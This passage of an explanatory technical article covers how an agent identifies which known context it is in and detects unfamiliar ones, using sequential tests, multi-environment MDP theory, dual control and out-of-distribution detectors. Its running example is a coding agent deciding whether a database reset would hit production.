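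Dutta and colleagues tested seven language models, the newest from 2025, on a version of Twenty Questions with up to 300 possible answers. The models narrowed down the candidates steadily but asked more questions than the best possible strategy requires. In another test, an agent had to write product descriptions in a style the user had not specified. It met the checked requirements in 1 of 24 cases when it asked nothing and in 9 of 24 when it asked up to two well-chosen questions, which took about twice as many tokens. The answers were simulated and always truthful, and none of the tests involved an irreversible action.

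### Wald's sequential test

When each observation is easy to make but provides only weak evidence, the agent needs a rule for how many to collect. Wald published the classic rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, it grew out of a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as wartime analysts for the US government.

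The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁. The agent first sets α, the tolerated chance of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, and β, the tolerated chance of accepting H₀ when H₁ is true. After each observation, it multiplies a running ratio by the probability of that observation under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀. It accepts H₁ if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and H₀ if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Otherwise it keeps observing. These bounds are slightly approximate because the last observation can carry the ratio past them.

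In the card game, the player must guess which of two cards has a duplicate in the deck, and returns each card after drawing it. The player is twice as likely to draw a card if it has the duplicate, so each draw either doubles or halves the odds that card 2 has it. In Bordais and Raskin's example, those odds start at 3 to 1. Drawing card 2 raises them to 6 to 1, and drawing card 1 lowers them to 3 to 2.

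A player who starts from even odds and wants about 1,000 to 1 needs ten more draws of one card than of the other, since each extra draw doubles the odds and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. On average, two draws in three favour the right answer and one favours the wrong answer, so the lead grows by one every three draws and the player needs about 30 draws. A player who had to fix the number of draws in advance would need roughly 80 for the same error rate. Raising the odds another tenfold takes only about ten more draws, so when observations differ between contexts, an agent can require very high odds before a consequential action without needing many more observations.

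In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a tester wants to know whether an agent still passes 90 per cent of its trials or has slipped to 80 per cent. A fixed sample needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs 52 on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has slipped. Savings of this size are typical, and no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average in either case.

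Wald's test takes the tolerated error rates as given. A Bayesian version derives the bounds from the loss for each kind of error and the cost of an observation. QuantEcon's online lecture *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* sets the cost of a draw at 1.25 and raises the loss for a wrong decision from 25 to 100 so that the decision-maker draws more often before deciding. The coding agent's odds against production are now about 26 to 1, so to reach 1,000 to 1 it needs further evidence that is nearly 40 times as likely on the other databases as in production. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Chernoff with extending Wald's approach in 1959 to cases where the decision-maker also chooses which experiment to run.

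### Planning for several contexts at once

Wald's player only watches and then guesses, but an agent's actions can change its surroundings as well as reveal the context. The agent therefore needs a policy for the whole task, and multi-environment MDPs are the standard model for finding one. Researchers judge a policy either by its average success across contexts (the prior semantics) or by its success in the context where it does worst (the universal semantics).

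The two can differ widely in the card game. Suppose the player starts with odds of 3 to 1 that card 2 has the duplicate and must guess after a single draw. The odds still favour card 2 whichever card comes up, so the player maximises average success by always guessing card 2. This wins three times in four overall, but never when card 1 has the duplicate. Guessing whichever card comes up wins only two times in three, but has that success rate with either deck.

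The average-case and worst-case semantics agree about near-certain success. If policies can bring the average probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, and the prior gives every context some probability, then they can do the same in the worst context. But a low average failure rate can still include a high failure rate in an unlikely context. If 5 per cent of requests concern production and the agent may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 of those, its average failure rate must be at most 1 in 20,000 to guarantee that it stays within that limit.

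Finding a good policy is easier when the hidden context is fixed. If the hidden part of the situation can keep changing, many questions about long-run success are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. For two fixed contexts, Raskin and Sankur gave efficient algorithms for deciding whether a single policy can reach a goal in both with certainty, or with a probability as close to certainty as desired. Deciding whether a policy can achieve a given lower success rate in both is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

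Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) proved in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* that, for any number of contexts, deciding whether one policy reaches the goal with certainty in all of them is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve such a problem with a reasonable amount of memory but may need exponential time. Bordais and Raskin showed how to approximate the best value to any precision under either semantics, using far less memory than earlier methods. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that restricting the agent to simple policies does not remove the difficulty.

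A robust policy may also have to remember a lot. Van der Vegt and colleagues construct a task with 2n contexts, arranged in n pairs. In the first half, the agent makes n observations, each of which rules out one member of a pair. In the second half, it gets n guesses at the true context. Since n candidates remain, the agent must remember exactly which ones they are to avoid wasting a guess. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of remaining contexts, or more than a billion for 60 contexts. This makes the policy hard to write out as a table, but the agent only needs a list of the contexts it has ruled out, which takes a few dozen bits.

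The best worst-case policy may also have to choose at random. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give an example with two contexts and two actions, where each action earns a reward of 1 in a different context and nothing in the other. Always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, but choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5. They also proved that for a task of fixed length with n contexts, the agent never needs to mix more than n fixed policies. Randomising makes sense when rewards add up over many attempts. It helps little before a reset, because an agent that tossed a coin in production would still destroy the records half the time.

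### A prior or the worst case?

Brice and colleagues argue that an agent should plan for the worst case when several models are plausible and nobody can defend particular probabilities for them, because an action with a good average result under an arbitrary prior can still have terrible results in one context. The coding agent's prior of 5 per cent for production came from past reset requests, so it could be badly wrong for a new developer who often works on the live service. The agent's two cues nearly cancel out between the test copy and production, so if those were the only possible databases, its prior for production would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 before it could reset without asking.

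The argument for using a prior is that worst-case planning ignores what the agent knows about how likely each context is. An agent that resets test copies a thousand times a day and touches production once a year has little reason to plan as though production were the most likely context. Adding a context to the library can never improve the worst-case value, however improbable the context is, so one far-fetched entry can make the agent overcautious everywhere. Under a prior, a rare context has little effect on average success. Bordais and Raskin proved that dropping a context with a probability of 0.01 changes the best achievable success rate by at most 0.01. But this bound applies to success rates, which lie between 0 and 1. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1,000, dropping the same context could hide an expected loss of 10.

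Wald's test offers a way to combine the two. Its error rates hold within each context, so a limit of one wrong reset per 1,000 production sessions does not depend on how often the agent works in production. An agent could apply such limits to its few consequential actions and use its prior for everything else, where constant checking would be a greater burden than an occasional wrong guess. The limits still depend on accurate likelihoods, and they cover only the contexts in the library.

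## Which tests tell contexts apart, and how many are needed?

Wald's test determines when an agent may stop repeating an observation, but the agent also has to choose what to observe. For example, the time of the latest write distinguishes a busy production database from an idle test copy, but not one idle test copy from another.

### Separation

One way to measure how well a test distinguishes two contexts is to compare the next states they predict. If pᵢ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ in context i, the distance between contexts i and j for that state and action is

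‖pᵢ(· | s, a) − pⱼ(· | s, a)‖₁ = Σ |pᵢ(s′ | s, a) − pⱼ(s′ | s, a)|

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The distance is 0 if both contexts respond in the same way, and 2 if no next state is possible in both. A library has separation λ if every pair of contexts is at least λ apart for some state and action. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proposed this condition to study robots trained in simulators. The most revealing test can differ from pair to pair, and two contexts may respond identically to everything else.

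The coding agent's two cues from the earlier example illustrate this. When a check has two possible results, the distance between two contexts is twice the difference in the probability of either result between them.

| Pair of databases | Time of latest write | Name of connection |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy and production | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Staging and production | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Test copy and staging | 0.5 | 1.0 |

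With the better check for each pair, the distances are 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0. The library's separation is therefore 1.0, the distance between the test copy and staging, which are the hardest pair to tell apart. The reset itself would be destructive and useless as a test, because it removes tables in the same way on all three databases and so has a distance of 0 for every pair.

### Identify-then-Commit

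Chen, Hu and colleagues also devised an algorithm that uses separation to find the true context. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to tasks that come in episodes and named it Identify-then-Commit. The agent has a perfect model of each of M contexts and faces one of them for H episodes of T steps each. It proceeds as follows:

1. Pick two of the remaining candidates at random.
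2. Find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
3. Go to that state, take that action and record the next state, until there are n records.
4. For each record, divide its probability under the first candidate by its probability under the second, and multiply the results. If the product is at least 1, discard the second candidate. Otherwise, discard the first.
5. Repeat until one candidate remains, then follow the best policy for it.

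The product in step 4 is the ratio that Wald's test tracks, but here the agent fixes the number of observations in advance. Often both candidates in a pair are wrong, and then it doesn't matter which one the agent discards. The agent misidentifies the context only if it discards the true one in a round that includes it. Mutti and Tamar choose n so that the chance of this is at most 1/(MH) in any round, and therefore less than 1/H over all M − 1 rounds.

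In step 3, the agent has a target state, but the fastest route there depends on the unknown context. It therefore takes each remaining candidate context in turn and tries the route that would be fastest if that candidate were the true one. One of these routes is the one for the true context, and the theory assumes that this route reaches the target state within an episode at least half the time.

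Mutti and Tamar measure the result by regret, the total reward the agent loses over the H episodes compared with an agent that knew the context from the start. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so an episode can lose at most T. They show that the regret is at most of the order of

T · M² · log(MH) / λ⁴

This leaves out a factor of log²(SMH/λ), where S is the number of states. One factor of M comes from the M − 1 rounds and the other from trying up to M routes for every record. Mutti and Tamar also analyse bandits, simple tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options (called arms) with unknown payoffs. A bandit has no states to travel between, so the same method needs only a factor of M instead of M².

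The number of episodes, H, appears only inside a logarithm because the agent loses almost nothing more once it has identified the context. Without a library, an agent's worst-case regret grows with √H. Going from a thousand episodes to a million multiplies √H by about 32 but only doubles log(H).

Mutti and Tamar also show that, for some libraries with separation λ, no algorithm can do better than a lower bound of the order of T · M · log(H) / λ. The two bounds leave open whether the true dependence is closer to M or M², and the gap between their λ and λ⁴ terms is large when λ is small. The lower bound holds only up to a fixed number of episodes, and its constant shrinks as that number rises, so it is of little use for very long runs.

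### Why the number of contexts matters

An agent might have to tell apart 64 databases that look alike, using 64 access tokens that each work on only one of them. It can distinguish any two databases by trying either one's token, but a token that fails rules out only one database. The agent may therefore need 63 attempts, and will need about 32 on average, whatever order it tries them in. Having a test that distinguishes each pair of contexts doesn't guarantee a test that divides the whole library into groups of similar size.

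This case supports the lower bound better than the example in Mutti and Tamar's proof, where each informative test splits the contexts in half, so an agent could seemingly find the right one by repeated halving, in far fewer than M tests. But Mutti, Kwon and colleagues later proved a lower bound for bandits that depends directly on how many contexts a test can rule out, in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* (2025). Their bound uses a ratio called the classification coefficient, which can be as large as M. To calculate it, they take the set of remaining contexts that is hardest to narrow down, choose the best test for it, and divide the size of the set by the number of contexts the test excludes when the true context is the least favourable one.

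If only four of the 64 databases are production systems and the rest are disposable, the coding agent can try the tokens for those four. If all four fail, it may reset the database without knowing which of the other 60 it is. Identify-then-Commit would keep testing until it identified the database, because it is designed to find the best policy for the true context, not to decide whether one action is permitted.

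### Clusters, trees and revealing policies

Mutti and Tamar describe three kinds of structure that make identification cheaper, and call libraries of this kind strongly identifiable.

In a clustered library, the contexts fall into clusters, and each cluster has one test that distinguishes all its members from all outsiders. The agent first finds the right cluster and then the right context within it. Mutti and Tamar's example is a film recommender that first finds out which genre a new user likes and then which films within that genre. For K clusters of at most N contexts each, K² + N² replaces M² in the bound. Eight clusters of eight need 7 + 7 = 14 eliminations instead of 63, and the leading factor falls from 64² = 4,096 to 8² + 8² = 128. (The theorem requires N to be larger than K, but only to simplify the logarithms.) The bound still grows quadratically if the number of clusters stays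 at eight while the library grows, because the clusters grow with it and N² soon dominates.

In a tree-structured library, the agent can always find a test that splits the remaining candidates into two groups, with every member of one group at least λ away from every member of the other. With 64 contexts and even splits, six tests are enough because each one halves the number of candidates. If each test can leave up to three quarters of the candidates, the agent may need about 15. The structure also requires that a single route reach the test state whichever candidate is the true one. Otherwise, the agent would still have to try many routes for every record, however few tests it used.

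The remaining structure is a small set of I revealing policies. In every context, at least one of them has an even chance or better of visiting all the informative states and actions in one episode. The agent runs these policies first, which Mutti and Tamar compare to lighting a torch in the dark before choosing a direction. It then uses the stored data to make all 63 comparisons, which take computing time but no further interaction.

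| What the agent can rely on | Leading factor | With 64 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | M² | 4,096 |
| K clusters of N contexts | K² + N² | 128, for eight clusters of eight |
| A tree of d questions | d | 6, if every split is even |
| I revealing policies | I | 3, if three policies are enough |

A coding agent's revealing policy could be a read-only script that prints the server's name, table sizes, the time of the latest write and the current login's permissions. If one script covers everything that differs between the databases, the number of tests needed hardly depends on the size of the library.

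Mutti, Kwon and colleagues show how an agent can use simulators of all the bandits to build a decision tree in advance. Each question in the tree asks whether the average payoff of one arm is above a threshold. If a context's predicted payoff is too close to the threshold, the tree keeps that context on both branches so that noise can't wrongly rule it out. Finding the shallowest tree is NP-hard, so the agent always picks the question that splits the remaining contexts most evenly. The resulting tree is at most about log M times as deep as the shallowest one.

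In a simulation with 40 bandits of 40 arms each, the tree identified the right bandit in fewer than 1,000 pulls on average. Each question takes many pulls to answer because the rewards are noisy. In another simulation, the informative arms were never the best ones. A standard algorithm that favours promising arms kept choosing arms that gave high rewards but little information, and its regret kept growing. Mutti and colleagues found that an algorithm that samples from a belief performed about as well as the tree. The tree settled on a context sooner but lost more reward while testing. Its main advantage may be that a person can read the whole plan before the agent carries it out. The paper leaves open whether the method extends from bandits to MDPs.

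### Policies that identify the context without being told to

An agent doesn't have to follow such a procedure explicitly. In domain randomisation, engineers train a policy in a simulator whose physical settings, such as friction, change at random from one episode to the next. Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that if training finds the policy with the best average performance, and that policy can remember what has happened so far, it will do nearly as well as one that identifies the context first. If Identify-then-Commit loses at most C in every context, the trained policy loses at most C on average. If there are M equally likely contexts, its loss in any one of them is therefore at most M times C.

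### When contexts are not well separated

Suppose the agent still has a perfect library and stays in one context, but some contexts are almost identical. Chen, Hu and colleagues proved that in the worst case any policy then loses at least on the order of √(DMH). Here H counts single steps, and D is the average number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states furthest apart. The square root arises because the agent can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√H in H steps. If it mistakes one context for another that differs by this much, it loses about 1/√H per step, or √H in total.

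This is reassuring for a robot whose estimate of friction is slightly off. It is less reassuring for the coding agent, because separation compares only next states, not the consequences of losing each database.

Learning is far harder when the agent doesn't know the library and enters a new, unlabelled context in every episode. *RL for Latent MDPs* proves that an agent may need at least about (SA/M)ᴹ/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best one, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of contexts. The proof uses a problem like a combination lock, in which only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one context. Wrong sequences earn nothing and give no hint of the right one. With 100 combinations of state and action, (SA/M)ᴹ is 2,500 for two contexts, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten.

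*RL for Latent MDPs* also gives an efficient learning algorithm for when the agent is told the true context at the end of each episode. A label that arrives too late to help with the current task can therefore still make it much easier to build a library for later tasks.

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, study a much stronger form of separation, in which every action in every state distinguishes every pair of contexts. They measure the difference δ by total variation distance, which is half the distance used above. The agent then learns something from every step, whatever it does. If it picks the most likely context after W steps, the chance that it is wrong is at most

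M · exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2)

With δ = 0.5, about 65 steps bring this bound down to 1 in 1,000 for three contexts, and about 90 steps do so for 64. The size of the difference, δ, matters much more than the number of contexts. With δ = 0.1 and 64 contexts, the agent needs about 2,200 steps. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a history of roughly log(M/ε)/δ² steps is close to the minimum. If episodes are much shorter, no algorithm can learn a good policy from a manageable number of them.

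One example is a robot that moves around a city without weather sensors. It may learn something about the weather from every step on a wet pavement, so strong separation is at least plausible. Strong separation isn't plausible for staging and production, so the coding agent has to look for the few commands that produce different responses in the two.

Even with strong separation and a perfectly known library, computing the best policy can take a very long time. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that approximating its value is NP-hard. Their planning algorithm works out what to do after every possible history of the first W steps, then commits to the most likely context. The number of such histories grows exponentially with W.

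### What the theory takes for granted

These results assume that the library contains a perfect model of each context. Identify-then-Commit is sensitive to small errors in those models because it permanently discards a candidate as soon as the agent observes something to which that candidate gives zero probability. Suppose the library gives zero probability to a production connection with "test" in its name. One old configuration file that uses such a name for the live server would then rule out production. If the library gave the same event a probability of 0.05, the agent would only lower its belief in production. Mutti, Kwon and colleagues relax the assumption somewhat. Their tree still works if the agent has estimated the payoffs from data, provided the errors are small compared with the separation.

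The theory also assumes that each repetition of a test gives an independent result. The coding agent can't get an independent result by running the same query again a second later, so it may have to wait or look for a different kind of evidence.

Another assumption is that the true context is in the library. Chen, Hu and colleagues assume this for simulators, as does *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025). If the true context is not in the library, Identify-then-Commit falsely accepts a candidate, because it always follows the policy for the last one remaining.

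Finally, the agent must be able to try again. In Mutti and Tamar's model, every episode begins in the same state, and the agent can reach any other state in half an episode on average. Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. They point out that a mechanical arm can quickly return to an earlier position. The assumption fails if the agent deletes a database that has no backup.

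### Probes that do harm

Chen, Hu and colleagues give a simple example in which the agent can't go back. It starts by choosing one of M actions, each of which is right in exactly one of M contexts, and nothing it sees beforehand distinguishes the contexts. The right action leads to a state that gives a reward at every later step, and any other action leads to a state that never gives one. With 64 contexts, the agent chooses wrongly 63 times out of 64 and gets no reward. It can then infer from the outcome that it was not in the context its action was right for, but it can no longer use that information.

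Identify-then-Commit could lead an agent into such a trap even when a safer test exists, because it chooses the test for which two candidates differ most and doesn't account for the damage the test might do. For example, the coding agent might learn a lot by stopping the database for a minute and checking whether customers' orders fail. It can calculate the expected loss of this test as it would for any other consequential action. If an outage in production has a loss of 100 and production has a probability of 0.037, the test has an expected loss of 3.7. Asking the developer has a loss of only 1 and gives a more direct answer.

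A stricter rule would allow only tests that are harmless in every remaining context. The agent would then have to recalculate the separation using only those tests, and the result may be much smaller, or zero. Halving the separation λ multiplies the regret by about 16 in Mutti and Tamar's upper bound. Halving the similar measure in the bandit bound of Mutti, Kwon and colleagues multiplies the regret by about four. Identifying the context with safe tests alone can therefore take considerably longer, though with read-only queries the delay may be only seconds. More tests can become safe as the agent rules out contexts. Once it has ruled out production with read-only queries, it could create and delete a scratch table to tell staging from the test copy.

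Control engineers have studied a related conflict since the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum published his theory of dual control in 1960 and 1961. In dual control, each input both steers the system and reveals how the system works. When the system's behaviour is uncertain, a smaller input is safer because its effect may have been misjudged, but a larger input is more informative because a stronger response is easier to measure.

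A standard example is a system whose output is b times the input u, where the controller doesn't know b exactly. Its estimate of b has mean m and variance v, and it wants an output of r. The expected squared error is (mu − r)² + vu², which is smallest when

u = m · r / (m² + v)

With r = 10 and m = 1, the controller uses an input of 10 if there is no uncertainty about b. The input falls to 5 if the variance is 1, and to 2 if it is 4. Measurement noise can hide the response to such a small input, so the estimate of b improves little and the inputs stay cautious. A dual controller accepts a larger error now to get a better estimate for later steps. The exact balance is very hard to compute except in small problems, because the calculation has to account for everything that later measurements might reveal about b. Rantzer's controller for a finite set of linear systems addresses the same trade-off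 with a worst-case standard.

Software agents can often avoid this trade-off. Feldbaum's controller has to use the same input to probe and to steer, whereas the coding agent can learn from a read-only query and be cautious only about the reset. The trade-off returns when the agent can tell the remaining contexts apart only by running a risky command.

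## How can an agent notice that no known context fits?

An agent can't tell from its belief over known contexts that all of them fit badly, because under Bayes' rule that belief depends only on how well each context fits relative to the others. Suppose the coding agent starts with equal priors for its three databases and makes an observation that has a probability of 0.001 on the test copy and 0.0001 on each of the others. Its belief in the test copy rises to 0.001/0.0012, or 0.83. It would reach the same 0.83 if the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.09 and 0.09, although the test copy would then fit well.

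The agent could add a fourth entry for "somewhere else", but it would then have to estimate how probable the observation is in places it has never seen. If it gives this entry a prior of 0.01, its belief in "somewhere else" rises to 0.20 when it estimates that probability at 0.01, and to 0.72 when it estimates it at 0.1. The agent has no records to help it choose between the two estimates.

A low probability doesn't rule out a context either. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million. The agent needs to know whether an observation is unusual for a given context, and it can judge this by comparing the observation with earlier ones from that context.

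### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Many detectors for image classifiers raise an alarm when the classifier is unsure which label to choose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this confuses uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity of the input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if it shares a feature that separates the two. It may also be unsure about a blurred cat, although cats are familiar. The coding agent can make both mistakes. After its two cues, it was unsure whether the context was the test copy or staging, both of which it knew. A restored backup on a test server, which it did not know, could leave it 95 per cent sure that the context was the test copy.

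Other detectors use the features a classifier has learned to measure how far an input lies from the training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The distance score did badly because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

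In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers had to see the new images to find those features, and the best features for one set of new images made detection worse on others. Similarly, a coding agent that has learned to tell databases apart by name and recent writes couldn't tell from either cue that a colleague's only copy of some findings is on the server.

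### Scores for a poor fit

A simple score measures how far an observation lies from the familiar ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is a list of measurements and μ is their average in a known context. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. For a single measurement, z is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. With several, the score can also pick out an odd combination of ordinary values. Suppose the numbers of customers and orders in a database usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the score is 2.4. If customers are 1.5 above and orders 1.5 below, it is 45.

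A system can also look familiar but respond in an unfamiliar way. To detect this, the agent needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. One such detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), trains several neural networks and draws a number of random predictions from each. Its score is the squared distance between the actual next state s′ and the closest prediction ŝ:

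z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

Using the closest prediction keeps the score low when several different outcomes are normal.

An agent can also measure how much the networks in such an ensemble disagree. If network m predicts ŝₘ and the average of the M predictions is s̄, the score is

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

The networks' predictions tend to agree where the training data was plentiful and diverge where it was sparse. The agent can compute this disagreement score before acting because it doesn't depend on the actual outcome. That also means the score misses a system that looks familiar but responds in a new way, since the networks agree on the same wrong prediction.

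*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement between networks' predictions to check a robot's actions before it takes them. Noisy surroundings also make predictions spread out, so the method subtracts each network's estimate of the uncertainty due to noise. In tests on a simulated car, the resulting safety monitor detected 95 per cent of unsafe situations, compared with 56 per cent for a monitor that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar. The car's model had no training data showing the car entering one of the danger zones, and it predicted that a car driving into that zone would jump to a safe and familiar place.

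These scores judge one step at a time, so they can miss a change that raises every error slightly. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the error at step t, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. If the agent's connection switches to another server and the average error doubles to 2, the sum grows by about 0.5 a step and the agent raises the alarm after about ten steps. A single error of 4 adds only 2.5, which disappears over the next five normal steps.

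*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes CUSUM as an application of Wald's sequential test. CUSUM in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence favours no change. A long stretch of normal behaviour therefore can't outweigh signs of a change that began a minute ago, as it could if the agent counted all past evidence equally.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the score above which the agent should raise an alarm. The agent collects n normal cases that it didn't use to build the detector and ranks their scores. To limit false alarms to a rate of α, it sets the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 199 cases and α = 0.05, this is the 190th lowest score. If the next case is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and ten of those are above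 the threshold.

The method works for any score, however crude, and any distribution of scores. But a strict limit on false alarms requires a lot of data. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs at least 999 normal cases.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the basic guarantee is only marginal, meaning it holds on average over the calibration sets the agent might have collected. With 199 cases, the true false-alarm rate for a particular set usually lies between about 2 and 8 per cent. Bates and colleagues also developed a method with a stronger guarantee that applies to the set the agent actually has.

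The argument about ranks requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one task aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the steps before it. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does the same for a two-armed robot. It uses the highest smoothed score in each normal run, so α limits the share of normal runs with any false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a constant threshold of this kind as simple but conservative. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) lets the threshold vary during the run to allow for stages when normal scores are high.

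Conditions also have to stay the same between calibration and use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour weaken the guarantee. A detector calibrated on last year's test copies may raise many false alarms this year because the copies have grown.

As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee limits only false alarms, even when its assumptions hold. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it and catch only 5 per cent of new contexts. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* offers a guarantee of a chosen rate of correct detections, but it calibrates its detector only on data from the training environment. Those data can't show how often the detector will catch new conditions. In the paper's tests on four control problems,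 the detector's overall AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88.

An agent with a library of known contexts can calibrate a threshold for each one and conclude that none fits only when an observation exceeds every threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α however large the library is, because at least 1 − α of normal cases fall within the true context's threshold. But a larger library makes the agent more likely to mistake a new situation for a known one. If a new situation had an independent 10 per cent chance of matching each of 20 contexts, it would match at least one 88 per cent of the time.

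### Which changes detectors find

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, their benchmark from July 2026. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs of a trained policy landing a simulated spacecraft, then tested them on 20 runs with each of nine faults. Each fault began a third of the way through the run. Four detectors used the scores above. The others used the error of a network trained to reconstruct normal observations, an estimate of how common a state is, statistics over a window of recent steps, and a Lyapunov measure of how quickly similar runs diverge.

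| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | State frequency | 0.997 |
| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Engine control stuck | State frequency | 0.919 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 |
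| Readings arriving late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

The detectors detected corrupted readings almost perfectly but had more trouble with changes in how the spacecraft responded. Late readings were hard to detect because each was a genuine reading from a few steps earlier. Larger changes were also easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but 0.608 when they were only 15 per cent larger than normal.

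A detector with a good AUROC can still raise its alarm late, because AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds and an agent has to use one. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 left after the fault began. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, so even clearly raised scores often stayed below it. The window statistics took 49 steps on average. When every movement was scaled up, they had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM (0.899) but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

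### Matched-time evaluation

A common way to test a detector is to compare its scores after a fault begins with its scores earlier in the same run. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on this test, but its scores also rose later in a run when there was no fault. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two thirds of normal runs as faulty, its AUROC was still 0.81.

Matched-time evaluation removes this advantage. For example, it compares the score at step 300 of a faulty run with the score at step 300 of a normal run that started from the same random seed. Under this evaluation, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. The figures in the table also come from matched-time evaluation.

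A follow-up from November 2026 applied the method more widely. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their own detector, ACTI, uses one model that predicts the next state and another that works backwards from the next state to the current one. At each step, it calculates

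i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities under the forward and backward models. It then measures how far i is from its normal value at that point in a run and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The researchers hoped that if a step was merely hard to predict, both models would find it equally hard and the difficulty would cancel out.

ACTI had the best average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. With thresholds set to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps, ACTI wrongly flagged 12.8 per cent of normal steps and PEDM flagged 22 per cent. ACTI was also more than 100 times faster.

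But the backward model added nothing measurable. ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward model, had an AUROC within 0.002 of ACTI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it over the full ACTI. The gains came from simpler parts of the design. Averaging over 20 steps instead of one added 0.040 to the AUROC, giving the models the agent's action added 0.010, and comparing each score with the normal value for that step added 0.009. In a pilot without matched-time evaluation, including the action had seemed to add 0.09.

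The 0.958 covers only noise, dropped readings, sudden shifts and stuck controls, all of which the best detectors had found fairly easily in July. The researchers left out the other faults because they couldn't reliably grade those faults' severity in all six environments. In separate tests on the lander, ACTI reached only about 0.68 for late readings and 0.72 for gradually growing movements. Its threshold also allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of normal steps, or about 25 in a run of 500, so an agent that stopped at every alarm would often stop for no reason.

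### DEEDEE and the case for simple detectors

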